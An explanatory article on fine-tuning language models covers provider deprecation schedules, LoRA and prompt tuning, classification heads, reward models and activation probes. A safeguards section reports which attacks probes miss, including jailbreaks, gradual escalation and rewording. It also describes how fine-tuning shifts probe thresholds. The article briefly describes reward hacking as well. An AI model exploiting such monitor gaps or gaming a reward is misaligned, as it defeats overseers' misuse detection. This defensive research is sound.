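OpenAI named GPT-5.4 nano as the "replacement base model" for tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano. The phrase suggests that customers could tune the new model, but OpenAI has added no models to its fine-tuning platform during the closure. It also plans to shut GPT-5.4 nano down on 1 April 2027. A firm that switched to prompting GPT-5.4 nano in October would have to move again about five months later, this time to GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's latest recommendation.

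Tuning GPT-4.1 mini for only 83 days of use is a poor investment. The firm may not have had the whole period to start tuning. If OpenAI applies its 60-day activity rule continuously, an organisation whose only tuned model stopped on 23 October could no longer create jobs from 22 December. But OpenAI's wording could also mean that it checked activity only once, on 2 July.

The running cost of a prompt is easier to estimate. A prompted routing model needs a description of each team and some examples with every support request, perhaps 1,500 tokens more than a tuned model, which needs little more than the request itself. At 500,000 requests a month, that adds 750 million input tokens, which would cost $1,500 at GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $2 per million. But the instructions are identical in every request, and OpenAI charges only $0.10 per million for cached input tokens. If nearly all the extra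 text came from the cache, it would cost about $75 a month, plus charges for writing it to the cache.

This estimate supports OpenAI's claim that prompting can be cheap, at least for a task with fixed instructions. Routing requests also probably doesn't need a model as strong as GPT-6.1 Sol, which is meant for complex work. Staff time may well cost more. If an employee checks 1,000 answers at 30 seconds each, one round of testing takes more than eight hours. The firm will need another round after each substantial change to the prompt.

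### Microsoft's extended support

Microsoft keeps fine-tuned models available longer than OpenAI does. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) said that existing customers could continue to train the two models after the base versions retired. Others had until 31 March 2026 to become fine-tuning customers. Microsoft had already announced in 2025 that it would continue to serve fine-tuned models after their base models retired.

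By June 2026, Microsoft had moved the dates back and extended the arrangement to other models:

| Model family | Tuned versions end at OpenAI | Base model retires on Foundry | Existing customers can train on Foundry until at least | Tuned versions end on Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
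| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

A tuned model on Foundry can run for a year after its base model retires. That gives a firm time to choose and test a successor, and lets existing customers continue with RFT on o4-mini. But a customer cannot transfer a model tuned at OpenAI to Foundry and has to retrain it there.

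Microsoft stops offering training to new customers when the base model retires, which for GPT-4.1 nano was 14 October 2026 under the June schedule. The firm in the example would have missed that date by nine days if it had waited for OpenAI's shutdown to look for an alternative. Even eligible customers will still have to move to a different model when the extension ends.

### Contract terms that matter

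The provider's promised service period is the first thing for a customer to check. OpenAI promises at least six months, with an exception for safety and compliance, but only three months for specialised variants. It warns that it may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. AWS keeps a model on Bedrock for at least 12 months after launch, and its end dates can differ from the developer's. These periods apply to the base model, so a customer who tunes one late in its life gets only the time that remains.

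Google Cloud excluded supervised tuning from its service-level agreements in December 2025, so those agreements did not cover tuning jobs that were late or failed. Google's newest tunable models are also in preview, which is another reason to be careful about building an essential service on them.

Owning a tuned model is of little use without the right to export its full weights, including those of the base model. The firm in the example would have lost the use of its tuned GPT-4.1 nano in October even if it had owned the model outright. By contrast, Google planned to retire its hosted versions of the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B on 21 October 2026, but customers can run both elsewhere. For a closed model, a provider's promise not to offer the tuned version to anyone else is more practical than ownership alone.

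A customer needs to know where the provider stores training files, how long it keeps them, who can read them and whether it may train its own models on them. Anthropic said that training data for Claude 3 Haiku stayed within the customer's AWS environment, but a customer can't tell from this when copies would be deleted. Terms can also vary between models on the same platform. In June 2026 Google revised its documentation on abuse monitoring and data retention and added partner-specific terms, including details of request logging for some Claude models.

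Limits on building competing models matter most when a customer leaves the provider. Suppose the firm generated its 400 training answers with GPT-4.1, using the distillation method that OpenAI recommended. If its contract restricts the use of OpenAI's outputs to train other models, the firm needs to check whether it may use those answers to tune an open-weight replacement. That restriction would not cover answers its own staff wrote, so it helps to record the origin of every training example from the start.

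## How do LoRA adapters and prompt tuning work when the weights are available?

A firm that moves from a closed model to an open-weight one must decide how much of the model to train. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA and prompt tuning leave the original weights unchanged and train a much smaller set of new parameters, which LoRA adds to the model's weight matrices and prompt tuning adds to its input.

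### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW has as many entries as W and training can set each entry separately. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept W fixed and wrote the change as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that the user sets. For an input x, the output is now

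W′x = Wx + (α/r) · B(Ax)

The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, and the matrix B turns those numbers into a correction to the output. Every correction is a combination of the r columns of B, so LoRA cannot reproduce a ΔW that needs more than r independent directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a task needs only a few such directions.

The usual starting values are small random numbers for A and zeros for B. BA is then zero, and the model begins training with exactly the behaviour of the base model. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W′, the gradients for the two thin matrices are

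∂L/∂B = (α/r) · G Aᵀ

∂L/∂A = (α/r) · Bᵀ G

At the first step B is zero, so the gradient for A is zero too and only B changes. A begins to change at the second step. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the adapter would never change.

Dividing by r keeps the correction from growing with the rank. BA is a sum of r products, each of a column of B and the matching row of A, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) shows that the expected first update is therefore the same at every rank. The early learning curves for different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank.

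A small example shows why the correction can become part of W after training. Let α and r both be 1, let W have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), let A be the single row (1, 2), and suppose training has set B to the column (0.5, 0). For the input (1, 1), W gives (1, 1). A gives 3, which B turns into (1.5, 0), and adding this to W's output gives (2.5, 1). Multiplying B by A first gives a matrix with the rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0). Adding that matrix to W gives W′, whose rows are (1.5, 1) and (0, 1), and W′ also turns (1, 1) into (2.5, 1).

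Merging adds (α/r) · BA to the original weights W. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, and subtracting (α/r) · BA restores W, apart from rounding errors. Older adapters can't be merged this way because they inserted extra layers with a nonlinear function between them. Hu and colleagues found that such layers slowed GPT-2 medium by 21% to 30% on single short requests, because the processor has to run them one after another.

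### Counting the parameters

Take a matrix of 4096 by 4096, a common size in models with about 7 billion parameters, and a rank of 16:

- W has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 entries.
- B has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries.
- A has 16 × 4096 = 65,536 entries.
- LoRA trains 65,536 + 65,536 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.78% of the number in W.

The number of parameters in a LoRA adapter is proportional to its rank. Thinking Machines reports that a rank-256 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has 700 million parameters, so a rank-16 adapter has a little over 40 million.

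LoRA also reduces the arithmetic. In full fine-tuning, each token needs three matrix multiplications, each about the size of W: one to compute the output, one to pass the gradient back to earlier layers and one to compute the gradient for W itself. LoRA skips the last one and adds six much smaller ones for A and B. For the matrix above, LoRA needs 33.9 million multiply-and-add operations per token, about 67% of the 50.3 million needed in full fine-tuning.

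The time saved can be smaller than this. Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second on each graphics processor when they tuned GPT-3 with LoRA, and 32.5 with full fine-tuning. But Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that standard LoRA software tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size. LoRA saves memory more dependably than it saves time.

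### What a weight holder can choose

A provider's API offers only a few settings, such as Google's adapter size. A person with the weights controls all of the following:

| Choice | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Rank r | How many independent directions the correction can use, and how large the adapter is |
| Scaling constant α | How strongly a given BA affects the output |
| Layers | Which parts of the model can change |
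| Learning rate | How far A and B move at each step |
| Loss | What training treats as an error; any formula with a usable gradient will do, including the alternatives to DPO that OpenAI leaves out |
| Optimizer | How the software turns gradients into changes to the parameters |
| Data order | Which examples the model sees first, and how often it sees them again |

**Rank.** The most detailed recent measurements are in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), who work at Baseten, a company that sells services for running and training models. On two customer datasets of 5,000 examples each, rank 8 gave a loss 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher than rank 64. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, as in the earlier examples.) Rank 32 came within 0.003 nats of rank 64. Doubling the rank from 64 to 128 reduced the loss by less than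 0.001 nats in three of four cases and raised it slightly in the other.

**Layers.** Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, which the model uses to combine information from different tokens. Later results support also adapting the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and contain most of the parameters. In Thinking Machines' tests, an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 0.24 billion, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference. Biderman and colleagues also found that attention-only adapters did worse on programming tasks.

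**Learning rate.** LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found a ratio of about 33, and their best LoRA rate was 0.001 for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They consider that rate a better guide than the ratio, which their data did not determine precisely. At 0.003, some of the larger models became unstable, and 16 runs of Llama-3.1-8B ended with a loss no lower than before training.

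A badly chosen learning rate can also make one method look better than another. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared plain LoRA with nine proposed improvements and found that, with the learning rate tuned for each method, the best results were all within 1% to 2% of each other.

Advice on the scaling factor α is inconsistent. Biderman and colleagues recommend setting it to twice the rank, because at rank 256 an α of 512 worked much better than 256 or 32. O'Neill and colleagues found that an α of 32, half the rank, worked best at rank 64, but they tried only one learning rate in that test. With the Adam optimizer, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the best value of one depends on the other.

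O'Neill and colleagues compared the optimizer AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, with a newer one called Muon. Muon gave a marginally lower loss on all four of their datasets and preserved more of the model's general ability to follow instructions. Answer quality on the customers' own tasks was about the same with both.

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes training a small Qwen3 model in stages that required it to look further and further ahead. LoRA reached the last stage with 5% to 15% less computation than full fine-tuning but needed 13% to 56% more steps. Each figure comes from a single run. When O'Neill and colleagues repeated their training data, the validation loss began to rise after about two epochs, and the model became worse at following general instructions.

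### Many adapters for one base model

Many adapters can share one copy of the base model, which saves a lot of storage. Hu and colleagues tuned GPT-3 at rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix and reduced the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred tuned versions then need about 354 GB, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

That ten-thousandfold reduction is unusually large because the rank was low and few matrices were adapted. O'Neill and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on all layers of Qwen3-8B, each with about 3% as many parameters as the model. At two bytes per parameter, each adapter takes up roughly half a gigabyte, compared with about 16 GB for a full copy of the model.

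An operator can merge a LoRA adapter into the model's weights or keep it separate. Merging suits a model that does one job, because the adapter then adds no computation at run time. But every request to the merged model uses the same adapter. To switch tasks, the operator has to subtract one adapter's weight changes and add another's, or keep several merged copies.

A server that handles many tasks can keep the adapters separate from W. Suppose the firm in the earlier example has one adapter for routing support requests and another for drafting replies, and a request for each arrives at the same time. The server multiplies both inputs by W in a single operation, then computes the routing correction for the first input and the drafting correction for the second, and adds each to its output. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, rank-16 corrections add less than 1% to the number of multiplications, though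 starting the separate small operations also takes some time. Thinking Machines notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, support this.

### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning replaces written instructions with a soft prompt, a short series of trained vectors. Normally a model converts each token of its input into a vector by looking up a row in an embedding table. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, added vectors of their own after this lookup. Training works as follows:

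1. The user creates p vectors of the same width as the model's token vectors. They can start as random numbers or as copies of the vectors for relevant words, such as "Billing" for a routing task.
2. The software looks up the vectors for the tokens of a training example and puts the p new vectors in front of them.
3. The whole series passes through the frozen model, and the software computes the loss as in supervised fine-tuning.
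4. Backpropagation carries the gradient through every layer to the p vectors.
5. The optimizer changes those vectors and nothing else.

The software needs the model's weights to carry the gradient back to the input, but it doesn't need the gradient for any of those weights. After training, the user stores the p vectors and puts them in front of every request for that task.

Twenty vectors of width 4096 contain 20 × 4096 = 81,920 parameters, fewer than the 131,072 in a rank-16 LoRA adapter for a single 4096 × 4096 matrix. The vectors take up 20 positions of the model's input, which the model has to process with every request.

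Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on Google's T5 models with SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. Smaller models did worse with a soft prompt than with full fine-tuning, but the gap closed at 11 billion parameters. The largest model did well with a single vector, while most others needed more, and going beyond 20 brought only marginal gains. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text, so the researchers first trained it to continue ordinary text, for 10% as many steps as its original training. Without this preparation, some of the mid-sized models never produced a valid answer on many tasks.

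### Prefix tuning

In prompt tuning, the added vectors affect later layers only through the model's own computations. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) instead places trained vectors at every layer. In each attention layer, every token has a key, which determines how much other tokens attend to it, and a value, which contains the information they receive. Prefix tuning adds trained keys and values for a few positions that don't correspond to any real token. Later tokens use them as if they came from earlier text.

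In a model with 32 layers and keys and values of width 4096, a prefix of 20 positions contains 20 × 32 × 2 × 4096 = 5,242,880 parameters, 64 times as many as the soft prompt above. Training these parameters directly was unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix and a neural network that generated the prefix from it, then discarded the network after training. Training still requires passing gradients through the frozen model.

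Prefix tuning trained 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and gave comparable results when GPT-2 turned tables into text. It was less successful at summarising news articles, where it scored 35.05 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human summary, against 37.25 for full fine-tuning. A larger prefix raised the score only to 36.05.

Hu and colleagues' tests on GPT-3 cast some doubt on the idea that soft prompts catch up with full fine-tuning once a model is large enough. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, full fine-tuning scored 73.8% and LoRA 73.4%. Trained input vectors reached only 63.1%, and trained values at every layer 70.1%, even though GPT-3 has about 16 times as many parameters as the largest T5. Hu and colleagues invented LoRA, so they may have put more work into tuning it than the other methods. The task also differs from the comprehension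 tests on which prompt tuning did well.

### Why a text-only interface cannot run soft prompts

A text interface converts the customer's text into tokens and looks up each token's vector, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows only 100,000 possible vectors at each position. A vector trained by prompt tuning can have any values and will almost never match one of these. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, describes not being limited to real words as a defining feature of soft prompts.

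Replacing each trained vector with the nearest token would change the prompt, probably enough to spoil it. Lester and colleagues looked up the nearest tokens for their trained prompts. They often found the class labels they had used as starting values, but otherwise could not interpret the results as instructions. A prefix is even harder to convert to text, because most of it enters the model after the embedding lookup. The customer also can't train a prompt or a prefix through such an interface, because it returns no gradients.

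A provider could remove these obstacles without releasing the weights. It could train a soft prompt on the customer's data, store it and attach it to requests that use a particular model name, as providers already do with tuned models. Someone who has the weights can pass the soft prompt's vectors straight to the model.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

The first results suggested that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning. The two methods nearly tied on WikiSQL, and on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 scored 91.7% with LoRA and 89.5% with full fine-tuning. But these tasks needed few new skills. Hu and colleagues expected a low rank to fail on harder changes, such as adapting a model to a language absent from its original training.

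Weak test methods may also have hidden small differences. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites 2022 research that found that earlier comparisons had used the same data to select the best checkpoint and to report its score. With separate data for these two steps and 10 to 20 runs per method, LoRA was 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

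Biderman and colleagues chose harder material. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, by continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens and by instruction tuning on datasets of about 73 and 103 million tokens. They searched for a good learning rate for each method. The scores are shares of problems solved, on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for school mathematics:

| Training | Best LoRA score, rank 256 | Best full fine-tuning score |
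|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 63.4% | 64.2% |

A LoRA rank of 256 was enough for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining. Lower ranks did much worse on code, with rank 16 scoring 35.8% and rank 64 scoring 41.7% after four epochs of instruction tuning.

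Biderman and colleagues also examined the weight changes that full fine-tuning made during continued pretraining on code. Capturing 90% of the variation in these changes required ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters. This may explain LoRA's shortfall, but it doesn't prove that the task required such a high rank, because full fine-tuning isn't designed to favor a low-rank solution even if a good one exists.

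*LoRA Without Regret* reports more favourable results for LoRA. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction and reasoning datasets at ranks from 1 to 512, tuning the learning rate separately for each condition. At high ranks, the loss fell along almost the same curve as in full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, it followed that curve at first and then decreased more slowly. The higher the rank, the later this slowdown began. Large batch sizes also worsened the loss more for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the result because its Tinker service trains LoRA adapters.

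Its explanation is that an adapter can store only a limited amount of information. As a rough guide, a network can store up to 2 bits per parameter, and memorising text takes about 1 bit per token. An adapter with 0.7 billion parameters could then hold about 1.4 billion bits, far less than the 20 billion needed for Biderman and colleagues' continued pretraining. This fits the gap they found there, but it fits their instruction tuning on code less well. A rank-64 adapter could hold about 350 million bits, nearly five times what 73 million tokens would need, yet it was still 8 points behind. Limited capacity is therefore a good reason to be wary of using LoRA on billions of tokens, but having enough capacity doesn't reliably predict that LoRA will do well on a smaller dataset.

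O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that full fine-tuning keeps a small advantage even on small datasets. They tuned nine models on 5,000 examples from each of four customers. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA at rank 64 achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The average gap shrank from 0.008 nats in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. At 0.003, full fine-tuning gives the correct tokens a probability only about 0.3% higher on average, which few users would notice. The training examples had all passed the customers' own quality checks, so the result may not hold for messier data.

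### Does LoRA forget less?

Tuning a model for one subject can make it worse at others. Biderman and colleagues measured this with three tests of common sense and school science. After continued pretraining on code, the average score was 61.7% with LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. After continued pretraining on mathematics, the averages were almost equal, at 61.6% and 61.3%.

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes much of LoRA's advantage to how researchers choose the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the rate that was best for learning the new subject. The newer experiments reproduced their finding when they chose the rate the same way, but a lower rate made full fine-tuning learn less and forget less. Across all the rates, some fully tuned checkpoint always beat LoRA on learning and forgetting together. Some of this evidence comes from tuning GPT-2,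 a much smaller and older model than Llama-2-7B, with the same optimizer used to pretrain it. Users should therefore test several learning rates before choosing LoRA to preserve the model's other abilities.

### LoRA in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning appears to need much less capacity than supervised training. Thinking Machines reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems even at rank 1. It argues that a grader's score for an answer provides about one bit of information, regardless of the answer's length. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each would therefore supply about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes other successes, including a project that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9.

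Experiments disagree about rank 1. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of 44.9% for full fine-tuning, 42.5% for standard LoRA and 40.5% for rank-1 LoRA. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the grader can check whether an answer is right.) Even if an adapter has enough capacity to store the information, training may not find a solution as good as the one full fine-tuning finds.

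Methods that help in supervised training can also fail in reinforcement learning. A LoRA variant called PiSSA starts A and B from the directions in which W has its strongest effect, and speeds up supervised training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) presents evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes its changes outside those directions. In the paper's experiments, PiSSA did no better than LoRA, and training with it often collapsed early at high learning rates.

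Raising the rank is also risky. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) tested LoRA with GRPO, a policy-gradient method like those described earlier. Performance was stable at low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones, and larger batches and more answers per prompt did not restore it. If a high-rank run fails this way, lowering the rank is a better first step than collecting more answers.

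## What does adding, removing or combining parts of a model make possible?

Besides training LoRA adapters and soft prompts, someone who has a model's weights can change the model's parts. One of the simplest changes is to replace the output layer, so that the model sorts text into categories instead of generating it.

### Classification heads

A model's last layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its final hidden state. To generate text, the model multiplies the last token's state by a large matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. With 100,000 entries and a width of 4096, this matrix has about 410 million weights. A classification head is a much smaller replacement with one row for each label:

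p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the final hidden state of the text's last token, W contains the rows of weights, and b adds one number to each label's score. The last token is the usual choice because most language models process text from left to right, so only that token's state can depend on the whole text.

Suppose the firm with the support-routing model has three teams and an open-weight model of width 4096. W has 3 × 4096 = 12,288 weights and b has 3, which makes 12,291 parameters. For a message about a late refund, the head might produce these made-up scores:

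| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.786 |
| Shipping | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.175 |
| Technical support | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.039 |

Each probability is the figure in the third column divided by the column's total, 9.406. If "Billing" is correct, the loss is −log 0.786, or 0.241, and training raises the score for "Billing" and lowers the other two.

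The firm can train only the head's parameters, W and b. It runs the frozen model once on each of its 400 messages, saves the hidden states (about 3.3 MB at two bytes per number) and fits the head to them on an ordinary computer. The head has about 30 parameters per example, so the firm needs validation data to detect overfitting. The firm can also train a LoRA adapter together with the head. Backpropagation then runs through the whole model, and the hidden states change so that the labels are easier to separate.

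Training with an adapter has a drawback if the firm also wants the model to write. *CLSGen* (2026) reports that training a model only to classify made its generated text worse, so its method trains for classification and explanation together. Training only a head avoids this problem because the rest of the model stays the same. The firm can also keep the adapter separate and switch it off when it needs text.

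### Getting labels through an API

A customer of a closed model can't attach a head, but can instead tune the model to write the label, as the firm did with GPT-4.1 nano. The customer can also buy embeddings, which are vectors that a provider computes from the customer's texts, and train a separate classifier on them.

A model that writes labels as text can be just as accurate as one with a classification head. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compared the two approaches on patents, using open-weight models for both. On a task with five categories, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a head and a LoRA adapter scored 0.860, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that wrote labels scored 0.853, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The scores are a version of F1 that equals accuracy when each document has exactly one label.)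 The head approach trained only 12 million parameters, compared with 168 million for the other, but was less reliable. Four of the eight training runs with that Llama model failed to learn the task.

The format of the label can affect the score more than the choice between the two approaches. On a second task, where a patent could belong to several of 14 categories, the Mistral model scored 0.262 when it answered with single letters and 0.838 when it answered with a JSON list. The software had trouble reading many of the single-letter answers. A head avoids this problem because it returns one number per label.

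The firm can also use these probabilities as measures of confidence. Yousefiramandi and Cooney suggest automatically accepting labels with a probability above 0.9 and sending those below 0.7 to a person. On the five-category task, the head's probabilities differed from its accuracy by an average of about 9 percentage points, so a firm should check such thresholds on its own data. Some APIs return token probabilities, which a customer can use in a similar way. But a head can only assign probabilities to the labels it has, so a message that belongs to none of the firm's three teams still gets three probabilities that add up to 1.

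Small models benefit most from a head. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) tested Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions. They paired each question with each possible answer, had the head give each pair a single score, and chose the answer with the highest score. On four of five tests, the model with 0.6 billion parameters did 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points better this way than when it wrote the answer's letter. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, none of the differences was significant.

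Adding a head can also make a model useful when it fails to write usable labels. In *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025) trained models to detect cognitive impairment from transcripts of people describing a picture. GPT-4o, tuned through OpenAI's API to write a label, reached an F1 score of 0.80. MedAlpaca, an open medical model, scored 0.06 when it wrote labels and 0.82 with a head. With only 71 people in the test set, the difference between 0.80 and 0.82 could be chance, but the difference between 0.06 and 0.82 is too large for that.

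Training a classifier on purchased embeddings is mathematically the same as training W and b alone, but the customer can't send gradients back into the model to improve the vectors. Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained heads on a frozen open-weight encoder (a model that turns text into vectors), not on a provider's embeddings. The frozen encoder scored 0.865 on the five-category task, and adding LoRA didn't improve the score. On the 14-category task, LoRA raised the best score from 0.833 to 0.871. Fixed embeddings may therefore be good enough when the categories are simple. If the provider retires its encoder, the customer has to buy new vectors for the training texts and retrain the classifier.

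### Reward models

A reward model estimates how much people would like an answer. It has a head with a single row of weights w, so it gives the prompt and answer together one score, r = w · h. People compare pairs of answers, and training minimises

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

where r_w is the score of the preferred answer, r_l is the score of the other, and σ is the same function as in DPO. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the model gives a probability of σ(0.8), or 0.690, that people prefer the first answer, and the loss is 0.371. This is also the loss that Sood and Savelka's method gives for a question with two possible answers. DPO uses the same formula with β times its bracket in place of the difference in scores, and so avoids training a separate reward model.

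The finished reward model can serve as the grader in reinforcement learning, which is useful for qualities such as tact that no string check can measure. Its weakness is reward hacking. For example, if people tended to prefer longer answers in the training pairs, the tuned model may learn to write long answers even when the question doesn't call for them.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations without changing the model's weights. The simplest kind multiplies the activations at one layer by a vector of weights and adds a constant, so for a model of width 4,096, it has 4,097 parameters. To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts, records the activations and fits it to predict the labels.

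A probe has to combine the scores of all the tokens in a text, which is difficult when the text is long. Suppose a request has 1,000 tokens. Ten in a row belong to a harmful question and score 5 each, and the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.94, which looks harmless. The maximum is 5, which would flag the request, but a single stray token scoring 5 would also flag a harmless text. A compromise is to average over every stretch of 10 tokens and take the highest result. This gives 5 for the request with the harmful question and −0.4 for a harmless text with one stray token, if its other tokens score −1.

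Probes aren't always better than simpler methods. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that in models above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as a probe. A probe's advantage is that it can flag a likely hallucination before the model has written anything.

### Probes as safeguards

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives detailed results for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested them on harmful security questions, on harmless ones, which can look much like the harmful ones, and on coding requests that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

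The problem with long texts was severe. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long requests. One of the probes based on the maximum missed none, but it flagged 82% of harmless long requests. The probe that the researchers selected uses weighted averages over stretches of 10 tokens. The table compares it with a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash that received written instructions to detect attacks:

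| Type of request | Probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
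| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks reworded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. Kramár and colleagues combined these rates into one error figure, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run, because Gemini already computes the activations when it processes the request.

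A false-alarm rate of 0.7% is still high for a service with many users. If 100 of every million requests were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 ordinary requests, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Flash classifies the rest. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges are wide. Google DeepMind says the research informed the misuse probes it has since deployed in Gemini, but the rates in the table come from its experiments.

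*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic tested on real traffic. A probe monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 for dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the probe's score is high enough, a second model examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores. During a trial in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The false-alarm rate can't have been much higher than 0.05%, since the flagged requests include any real attacks. The system used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous classifiers. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat it, paid testers found one serious vulnerability.

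Google DeepMind and Anthropic could do this because they hold their models' weights. A company that hosts an open-weight model can train the same kind of probe, but a customer without access to the activations can't.

Fine-tuning can change how often a probe raises false alarms, even when the new training data is harmless. A probe raises an alarm when its score passes a fixed threshold. If tuning raises every score by the same amount, harmful texts still rank above harmless ones, but more harmless texts pass the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that after harmless model updates, probes ranked texts almost as well as before, but their false-alarm rates changed. Resetting the threshold with examples of harmless text restored the intended rate, so anyone who tunes a monitored model should reset it after each update.

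### Extending the tokenizer

A tokenizer designed mainly for English often splits words in other languages into many pieces. That makes each request longer and more expensive. Adding tokens for a new language takes four steps:

1. The user chooses frequent words or word fragments in the new language and adds them to the vocabulary.
2. The software adds a row for each new token to the embedding table at the model's input and to the output matrix.
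3. Each new row gets a starting value.
4. The user continues pretraining on text in the new language, so that the model learns to use the new tokens.

A new token's row often starts as the average of the rows for the pieces it replaces. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses the name "Layla" as an example, which a tokenizer had split into "L", "ay" and "la". If their rows were (0.2, 0.6), (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.3), the new row would start at (0.2, 0.3). *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) notes that good starting values help the model learn new tokens more efficiently, but that most studies use the average.

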